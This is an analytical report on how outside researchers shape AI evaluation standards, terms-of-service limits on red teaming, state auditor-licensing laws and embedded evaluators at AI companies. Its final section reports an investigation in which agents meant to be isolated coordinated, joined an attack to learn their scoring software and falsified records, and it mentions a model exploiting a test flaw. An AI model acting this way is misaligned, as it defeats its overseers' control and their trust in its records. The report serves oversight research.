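The process often takes about three years. An outsider has the most influence at the second stage, when somebody has to propose a structure and definitions. By the enquiry stage, a good comment may improve a clause but is unlikely to change the approach. To take part early, an American researcher would join INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42.

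Sending a comment requires only the time to write it, but regular participation requires much more. A university researcher who works on drafts two days a month and attends two week-long meetings a year would spend 34 working days a year, or about 100 over three years, plus travel. INCITS also charges its members annual fees, though Britain's national body does not. A large company can give this work to a salaried standards specialist, while an academic has to take the time from research and gets no paper out of it.

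SC 42 records each comment in a table with the proposed change and the committee's response. These tables would show whose requests succeeded, but ISO circulates them only to participants. NIST publishes the submissions it receives, but the process it describes does not include a reply to each one.

NIST's "zero drafts" project is meant to make early participation easier. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a draft and revises it before any formal committee sees it. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the ways to contribute, which include email, listening sessions hosted by other organisations, and NIST's own consortium. But NIST expects the text to change again once a formal body takes it up, so an outsider who wins an argument over the zero draft may have to win it again in the formal committee, where participation takes 100 days.

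### NIST's consortium

The member list that NIST published in 2024 has 225 entries for 224 organisations, because Humane Intelligence appears twice. About half the entries are businesses, and another 38 are universities or parts of them. The list includes METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It also includes several banks, the oil company BP and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

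Outsiders outnumber frontier developers many times over on this list. But an organisation would get a single line whether it wrote half of a document or never opened it, so the list records attendance at best.

Membership later passed 280. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name, called the group the NIST AI Consortium, and widened its purpose to include innovation and the promotion of American AI. It set up six task groups:

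- the draft standard on AI testing
- a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and impacts
- gaps in evaluation methods
- the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis
- templates for documenting models, data and tests
- chemical and biological security, which restarted a group from the old consortium

NIST takes new members with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis, and each must sign a research agreement. These rules don't exclude a small university group, but joining is easier for an organisation that already follows NIST's announcements and has a lawyer to read the agreement.

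NIST attributes the new direction to its own strategy, an executive order and the White House's AI Action Plan, and mentions no request from members. So the best-documented change in the consortium's history came from the government. The consortium's name has since changed again, because another executive order required agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

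The consortium lets its members comment on federal texts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for another group, Task Group 8, for organisations that build or evaluate highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of this group gave feedback on ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act without instruction during training or testing. Giving feedback is more involvement than attending, but the ExecutiveGov report does not identify any wording that changed as a result.

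### Comments on the draft testing standard

NIST released the outline of its testing standard in July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, sent several requests. The trade groups TechNet (2025) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also submitted comments, as did Hugging Face (2025) and the American College of Radiology (*ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard*, 2025). One individual, the blogger rafalfryc, asked NIST to settle how much of a model an auditor may examine (*Comments for NIST’s “Zero Draft” on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, 2025).

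The table sets some of these requests against the outline.

| Request | Who made it | The July 2025 outline |
|---|---|---|
| A separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI | Frontier Model Forum | One framework for every type of AI system |
| Different guidance for models and for the systems built on them | Frontier Model Forum | Mentions both but does not define either |
| Guidance on marginal risk | Frontier Model Forum | Nothing |
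| Submission to SC 42 | Frontier Model Forum | Already planned |
| A rule on auditors' level of access | rafalfryc | Asks for support and independence for assessors, but sets no level |
| An exemption from audits for open-source models | rafalfryc | Nothing |

At the end of July 2026, more than ten months after comments closed, NIST still listed the testing standard as an outline, so there was not yet a draft to show whether it had adopted suggestions from the companies or anyone else. The project's other zero draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, had reached a full first draft. The Forum wanted NIST's plan to include a submission to SC 42, but the plan already did.

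NIST has meanwhile published related documents. In November 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring the uplift people get from AI. This is close to the marginal risk the Forum had asked about, meaning the risk a model adds to what other tools already make possible. But researchers were running uplift trials long before the Forum wrote its letter, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the Forum influenced NIST.

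On marginal risk, the Forum wants evaluators to consider comparing a model with "other available applications and resources", which could include a rival company's model. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the internet alone, 30% with the rival's model and 32% with the new one. The new model adds 22 percentage points compared with the internet but only two compared with the rival. If every developer used the second comparison, each new model could look nearly harmless while the total risk kept rising. An outsider who wanted the internet as the baseline would have good reason to comment on that phrase.

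A count of comments would also miss the advantage the Forum had from its earlier work. It asked NIST to draw on four technical reports the Forum had already published, including one on third-party assessments. A finished report is more useful to someone writing an appendix than a complaint that the appendix is missing. Outside groups with enough staff can produce such reports too. For example, the Forum's own footnotes cite METR's survey of safety frameworks.

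The timing of comments also matters. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the first draft of AI 800-2, its separate guidance on automated benchmark tests. On the last day, a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups praised the work and asked NIST to expand it, in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). In July, the international network of government institutes issued guidance that builds on AI 800-2 and cites the first draft. Other governments had therefore already begun to use the text that the coalition wanted to change, whatever NIST eventually does with the letter.

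### The EU's code and the European committee

The European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write its code of practice on general-purpose AI models. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up to comment. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out in July 2025.

A chair who decides what goes into the next draft has far more influence than a commenter. But the chairs had to write a code that developers would sign, because it is voluntary. The developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. There is a fair case for such meetings, since a testing rule is useless if nobody can carry it out, but civil society groups had no equivalent. The successive drafts show what changed, but not whose comment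 was responsible.

The final code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that carries systemic risk. A developer may skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception makes the rule depend on how many evaluators exist. There are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide, and fewer can handle a given subject, so a developer might well search in good faith and find none available.

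JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the formal European standards for high-risk AI systems. Once the EU has recognised these standards, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 committee members and reported that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

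The standards organisations reply that the process is open, that national delegations vote rather than companies, and that the committee has a group devoted to inclusiveness. Both accounts can be true, because a delegation casts its country's vote but its members decide what to say, and many of them have employers with an interest in the outcome. Grouping consultancies with companies also makes the count less precise, because a consultant may be working for a developer, a hospital or no particular client. Like NIST's list, the count cannot show whose wording was kept.

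The committee fell well behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC approved shortcuts. Small groups of experts could finish the delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could be published without the usual final vote. There were good reasons to hurry, but each shortcut removes a chance for part-time participants to object.

### AILuminate: a test written jointly

MLCommons wrote its safety benchmark AILuminate in a working group that included companies and academics and was led by people from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. The first full version, released in December 2024, covers 12 types of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. Software grades a model's answers and calculates the share that break the rules.

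The working group also fixed the grades in advance. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are violations. The other grades compare it with a reference built from openly available models. If 4% of the reference's answers are violations, a system with 3% is "Good", one with 1.5% is "Very Good" and one with 15% is "Poor". By contrast, xAI chose the pass mark for its own model on the honesty test MASK. A company in the AILuminate group had to persuade the other members to accept a threshold, though the published grades do not show who argued for which one.

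MLCommons runs the official test using the private half of its prompts, so no single company controls that half. The test is still not independent of industry, because companies are members of MLCommons and help fund it. A member also knows the hazard definitions and could prepare its model for them without seeing a private prompt.

### Ten languages and one guidance document

The government network's members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and Kenya, have very unequal resources. In 2025 they ran a joint test led by Singapore and published it as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The test covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

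The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models. The prompts tested how the models handled privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to get around their safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people checked them. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants concluded that translations had to fit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

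A team working only in English could not have discovered this, so the members who supplied the languages changed what the test could detect. It is less clear whether they changed the rules for later tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points the network agreed on. The last is that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in different places.

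In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The introduction mentions that people use AI across languages, but the instructions don't cover testing in more than one. This is partly a matter of scope, since the guidance is mainly about what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards. But a model's abilities can also differ between English and Kiswahili, so scope doesn't fully explain the omission.

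Singapore's contribution is much easier to find than Kenya's. The guidance refers readers three times to a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications, and repeatedly recommends Singapore's Moonshot software alongside Britain's Inspect. None of its 27 references is by a Kenyan public body. The document doesn't list who drafted each part, so Kenyan officials may have secured changes during meetings. But a member that has already published a manual or software package can get it cited, and producing one takes money.

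Some of the advice is also harder to follow on a small budget. The guidance suggests using 70 to 80% of a benchmark's questions to tune the test and keeping the rest for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune prompts to the questions they score. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that might leave 25 for the score. If the model gets half of those right, the standard error is 10 percentage points and the 95% margin is about 20 either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more. But a group that can't afford more questions has to accept either a badly tuned test or a very imprecise score.

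The guidance acknowledges that many evaluators are short of resources, but leaves open what they should do first and whether versions of a test that use fewer resources count as good practice. France's institute addressed this in a companion article. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the article as advising evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform and run light tests before deciding whether to test in more depth. Singapore and Canada wrote the other two companion pieces.

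One passage in the guidance shows outside work changing an official text. It tells evaluators to define precisely and operationally what they are measuring, acknowledge what they have left out, and justify the benchmark's relevance with real-world applications. These instructions closely follow a checklist in *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper led by Oxford researchers and listed in the guidance's bibliography. The passage also uses the paper's word, "phenomenon", for the thing being measured, which the guidance normally calls a "construct".

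This is better evidence of influence than a membership list, because the source and the resulting text are both public. But the influence did not come through a consultation. Several of the paper's authors worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, which coordinated the network in 2026 and led the work on the guidance, so the people responsible for the text probably already knew the checklist.

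## Reviews of contracts and laws: permission, protection and licensing

The researchers whose checklist reached the government network's guidance had colleagues inside the institute that led the writing. Most people who test AI products have no such connection and no invitation from the developer. They open an ordinary customer account and accept the company's terms of service, the contract that defines what customers may do. The obvious way to test whether a model will help with a forbidden task is to ask it to, but that request may break the contract.

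### What the terms prohibited

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and the image generator company Midjourney. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Each company published a list of unacceptable uses, and customers who ignored it broke the terms of service and risked a closed account or a lawsuit. Most of the companies banned jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards, whatever the purpose, but Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests if the researcher immediately reported any forbidden output.

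Researchers often could not tell how a company would apply these rules. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much about how they detected violations, and only Google and Inflection gave users any real explanation when they blocked something. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher whom Anthropic suspended in early 2024 would therefore have known roughly how the company detected violations, but would have had no real explanation and no established way to appeal. The team also asked OpenAI by email which research its policy exempted and got no reply.

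The review mentions researchers who lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge how many cases there were or whether the companies had good reason to act. The case it documents is that of the artist Reid Southen, one of its co-authors. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or refund, while he was investigating what he and Gary Marcus called its "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also revised its terms to threaten customers whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

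The evidence on how much research the terms prevented is weaker. It comes from informal conversations among the team and their colleagues, who described choosing tamer subjects or sharing sensitive findings only with people they knew. The team points out that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up on safety research, so it may understate the problem. But researchers who have had trouble with a company are also more likely to help write a paper about it, which would lead the sample to overstate the problem.

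The terms did not stop this research, since the review cites dozens of published attacks on commercial models. But they may have influenced which models researchers studied. Most of the work was on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and Meta's Llama, which researchers could download and attack on their own computers. If this pattern is general, a developer that strictly enforces its terms will have fewer published flaws than an equally flawed rival that does not.

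Some companies gave researchers free credits or early use of a model through access programmes. These programmes helped the people who got in, but companies often did not tell applicants that they had been rejected. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, though nobody has measured whether it did.

### Two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary promises, which they call safe harbours.

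The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, in particular under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, or the copyright law against circumventing technical locks. In return, researchers would follow published rules that require them to respect other people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The review cites no lawsuit by an AI developer against an academic evaluator. The closest example is OpenAI's claim, in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

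OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours, but these covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. They did not protect a researcher who got a chatbot to write hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so their safe harbours offered little protection to researchers who had annoyed the company.

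The technical safe harbour is a promise not to close researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues sketch how it might work. Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about self-harm in Welsh. Before starting, she registers her name, university, account key, topic and dates. When the company's filters flag her account, its staff look up the registration and check that her university is on an agreed list, that her requests match her topic, and that she has not broken the disclosure rules. If they are still worried, they can suspend her, but they must give the university a reason. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of around 30 days.

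In March 2024 an open letter asked companies to adopt both promises. ReadWrite, a technology news site, counted more than 200 signatories at the time, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) gives a later total of over 350. Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. This is unusually direct evidence of outside influence, because the review says that OpenAI was responding to the draft.

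A Stanford HAI brief reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection by February 2025. This is weaker evidence than it appears that there was no progress in the preceding year, because the brief mostly summarises the 2024 review and was written by some of the same people. The review examined the policies for GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which the companies have since replaced with newer models. It describes early 2024 and is a poor guide to what any particular company's contract allows in late 2026.

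### Sheltering malicious users

One objection to companies promising not to close researchers' accounts is that a criminal could claim to be doing research. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could register a study of weapon instructions, and the company might then hesitate to close the account.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do rather than who they say they are. Anyone who uses the output to cause harm or breaks the disclosure rules loses it, and a court can examine the facts afterwards. The promises also would not cover crimes, because a company can give up its own right to sue but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

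This seems to work well for lawsuits, which always come after the event. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company that suspects a customer of planning an attack wants to cut off access immediately. The registration scheme helps by putting a university's reputation behind the researcher, while leaving the company free to suspend the account before the dispute is settled. But it favours people with institutions. Southen, an artist, apparently would not have counted as belonging to a recognised research body, though he is the review's best example of someone who needed protection. Longpre and colleagues accept that the counterarguments deserve more attention and that nobody has good data on the trade-off.

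Account bans also prevent only a limited amount of harm, because a determined criminal can open another account or download an open model. A university researcher is more likely to obey the terms, so strict rules may leave some flaws known mainly to people who exploit them.

### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a co-author of the review, complained in ReadWrite's report that the only thing that worked was a "gotcha" moment that publicly embarrassed a company.

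Software security has a more orderly routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. At an October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI summarised, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that AI had no such established routine. If he finds a flaw in a model that other businesses have built into their products, it affects those businesses as well as the developer, and it isn't clear which of them he should contact.

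Ordinary bug reports also suit AI flaws poorly, because a typical software bug happens every time someone follows the same steps, while a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 3% of the time, a staff member who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97^20) of seeing nothing wrong and may well close the report. The finder therefore needs to supply the failure rate, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model.

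People may also disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw at all. A crash is clearly a flaw, but reasonable people can differ over whether a joke is hateful. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework called coordinated flaw disclosure, which adds a process for settling such disputes. It also includes more detailed model cards, automated checks of reported flaws, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for a model.

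But Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, told the workshop that finding AI vulnerabilities was very similar to finding software ones. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. The existing routine for software vulnerabilities could therefore handle a good share of AI reports. It is least suited to reports of bias, toxicity and other harmful output, and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needs to explicitly protect researchers who study these problems.

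### Four state laws and a federal bill

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as xAI and Anthropic did with parts of their safety frameworks. Laws are harder to repeal, and in 2026 several American states passed laws about outside evaluators. These laws mostly set out who may officially check AI systems. Several use the concept of an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a public authority licenses or designates to do these checks.

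The table compares four of these laws with a federal bill. The details for Illinois, Connecticut and Congress come from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper.

| Measure | Who must undergo evaluation | Who may evaluate | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors that the state designates as IVOs, including academic institutions | The state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
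| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors may carry out certain audits | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, once a year | Competent auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies | 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody, but companies can volunteer | Up to five IVOs that the state selects | Pilot programme under a law passed in May 2026 |
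| FRONTIER AI Act (proposal) | Very large frontier developers, every six months | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | Not in force |

Of the four state laws, only Illinois's requires a developer to undergo an evaluation. California's SB 813 explicitly makes hiring an IVO optional, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have let California's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, and later a plan for a state commission on AI standards. Under the final version, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

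Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because the presumption would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier. But dropping it also removed developers' best reason to hire an IVO. Connecticut kept a milder incentive by offering companies whose systems pass "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

The software industry group BSA objected in August 2026 that California's scheme was premature because the state had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what an audit should examine. Licensing auditors before requiring audits is a little odd, but a state that waits for a mandate before building up a supply of auditors may find that nobody can carry out the audits. Illinois will need qualified auditors in 2028, and the EU's code excuses developers who cannot find any.

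### Access under the laws

SB 813 does not give an IVO any right of access. An IVO submits its methods to the state for approval, but it can use them on an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Neither the official digest of AB 1405 nor the IVO paper's comparison of the other measures mentions a right of access. A licence can therefore certify that an evaluator is capable of deep testing without giving it the access it needs to do that testing.

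To fill this gap, the paper proposes that the IVO write a plan before testing that lists the information it needs. An oversight body, which need not be part of the government, would check that the list was proportionate to the risk. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

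The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, provides a precedent. Researchers who request data under the act must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can offer other data instead. An AI version would be harder to run, because evaluators may want to examine a model's internals as well as receive files. But the same basic procedure would apply, and outsiders would not have to rely only on companies' goodwill.

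### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill with supporters in both parties, was introduced in July 2026 and had not advanced by October, according to the IVO paper. It would require very large developers to have licensed IVOs check twice a year that the developers are reducing catastrophic risks. A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provides for audits twice a year. It would override some state laws on AI, so the rules in the table could change before they take full effect.

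### Catastrophic risks and large developers

The IVO paper's main complaint is that lawmakers have designed this system around frontier companies and catastrophes. The mandatory audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER AI Act both concern catastrophic risk. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government step in only when there is an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most people harmed by AI will be harmed in smaller ways, such as when an employer's software wrongly rejects their job application.

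The paper argues that evaluators should test AI where people use it. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent check. Testing the model alone can't distinguish between these uses. In one survey, 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI for at least one business function, so there are many uses to evaluate outside the frontier companies.

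Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence co-wrote the paper, and her company could gain from a broader market. The criticism still fits the compulsory measures well, but it fits the voluntary ones less well because SB 813 applies to AI systems generally and never mentions catastrophe, and Connecticut's pilot tests systems against harms the state chooses. Legal duties create the steadiest demand for evaluators, and that demand will probably be for work on catastrophic risk, with evaluation of other risks left to voluntary participation.

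Lawmakers could defend this division by arguing that compulsion makes sense where voluntary research is impossible. Outsiders can already test a public chatbot for bias, but they can't test an unreleased model for help with biological weapons unless its developer lets them in. But people who evaluate everyday systems often need records too. The paper describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data about its own algorithm, and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely information. An employer that buys a hiring tool could easily be in the same position.

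### Could a small academic group qualify?

Under SB 813, a professor and two doctoral students who have written a good test for deception could at least apply, because the definition of an auditor covers individuals and partnerships as well as academic institutions. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the group could propose its test.

The professor would have to decide whether to apply personally or through the university. The university has lawyers and security staff, which would help because the state can suspend an IVO for poor record-keeping or cybersecurity lapses. But it may have research contracts with the companies the group wants to assess. If the professor applied alone, she would avoid most of those conflicts of interest, but she would have to produce the annual reports herself and keep unredacted copies for five years of anything she blacked out.

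Free credits might disqualify the group from assessing the company that supplies them. SB 813 requires the state to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. A team that can't run its tests without a company's credits is arguably dependent in this sense, though the state has until 2028 to settle such questions.

If the group wants to do official audits, it also faces a fee under AB 1405. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must pay the fee annually, and the state has yet to set the amount. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and fees had to cover all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000. The fee may be much lower if the state contributes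 from general taxation or far more auditors register, but even $10,000 to $20,000 would be a serious expense for three people.

Auditors also cannot seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. The rule is reasonable but awkward for a final-year doctoral student whose most likely employers are the companies she audits. An earlier version would also have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, but legislators seem to have accepted less auditor independence to make the work more attractive. AB 1405 partially exempts licensed accountants from its reporting and independence rules under certain conditions, which gives large accounting firms a further advantage.

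The group's chances look worse in Connecticut and Illinois. Connecticut will select at most five IVOs. Illinois requires a yearly audit of a very large company, which is too much work for three people with teaching duties.

A small group could more realistically join a bigger team. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks some of the expertise. SB 813 seems to allow this, because an IVO can employ its experts or engage them in some other way. The IVO paper goes further and proposes designating small groups for particular kinds of work, with less paperwork to match their size. If the group is a subcontractor, though, the lead firm might decide whether to use its test.

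The group might have more influence on the standard without a licence. California has to convene working groups and consider existing methods from standards bodies, auditors, AI companies and independent experts when it draws up its criteria. The law reserves places on the working groups for engineers from competing AI companies and for AI safety experts. It lists academic institutions only among those the state should consult "as appropriate", so the professor would need to join as a safety expert.

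Researchers who only want to publish probably don't need a licence. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 defined "covered audit" to include any assessment against an "advanced safety standard", which might have covered some independent benchmark tests. SB 813 now limits the term to audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a professor who jailbreaks a chatbot for a paper isn't conducting one. But the bill doesn't stop the developer from closing her account, and the federal discussion draft would grant immunity from lawsuits only to licensed IVOs.

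## Outside evaluators inside the companies in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside researchers, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the companies with internal tools and some contact with staff. No law required the companies to admit these researchers, and a licence to audit AI systems does not include a right to access them, so the two sides had to negotiate what the evaluators could see, whom they could question and what they could publish.

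### What each side had asked for

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described three jobs for outside assessors: confirming a developer's own tests, checking its safety claims with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum wanted assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary" and to prove they could protect secrets before receiving any. It left funding and the rules for sharing findings to future work.

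OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, is mostly about what makes a result believable. OpenAI wants evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models, since each purpose needs a different harness. It also wants them to check for misleading results. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, for example, was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. When Britain's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as many tokens in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

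This is good advice, and it would also improve developers' own reports. OpenAI also asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own agent software. That probably makes the tests more accurate, but it gives OpenAI some say in how it is tested. OpenAI did not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, which became the main subject of its embedded assessments six months later.

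The evaluators' own terms are in AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which helped to write it, sets out how it meets each of five conditions:

1. *Sufficient access and resources.* SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and asks for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, its public report says so.
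2. *Few conflicts of interest.* It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which. Payment never depends on the result.
3. *Control of the analysis.* It chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. The developer sees the report in advance to identify confidential business information.
4. *Transparent methods.* It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which version of the model and for how long.
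5. *Protection of sensitive information.* It withholds protected intellectual property and anything that might help someone cause biological harm. Developers can't use redactions to hide a bad result, and SecureBio states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 on some points. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. It also gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. This is SecureBio's own account of its conduct, but it is specific enough for a reader to check a published report against it.

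METR's freedom to publish its findings varied in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers, none of which had the right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but said the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. In June, however, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

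### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was closer to embedded evaluation than an ordinary test is, because the researchers worked on OpenAI's premises with internal records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them under contract, works at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

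The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test's scoring software worked. The agents had also researched ways to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained small falsifications, so the investigators couldn't fully trust even the raw evidence.

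OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the team back on 5 August to clarify how it had put the data together and to run more experiments. The team noted in its second report that the data was incomplete, and on 15 August OpenAI invited the team back again and provided a fuller set of transcripts. The extra time allowed the team to correct at least one mistake. It had thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, meant a project stage, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of an important coordinator.

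To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of the three people would have had to read about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team disclosed this problem, but readers can't tell from that disclosure which of the finer details to doubt. More days on site would have allowed more checking by hand.

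OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the team paraphrased some of the others. The team also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to the statement on the first page, OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions except those noted in the text.

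A footnote about the drafting is probably more important than any of the redactions. Wijk and colleagues disclose, to their credit, that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The pressure they describe comes from the company's freedom not to invite them next time, so it would remain even if a contract gave them complete control over the text.

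A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it. METR's own proposal is less drastic. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

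### Promises, an accord and a letter

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring evaluators into the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess.

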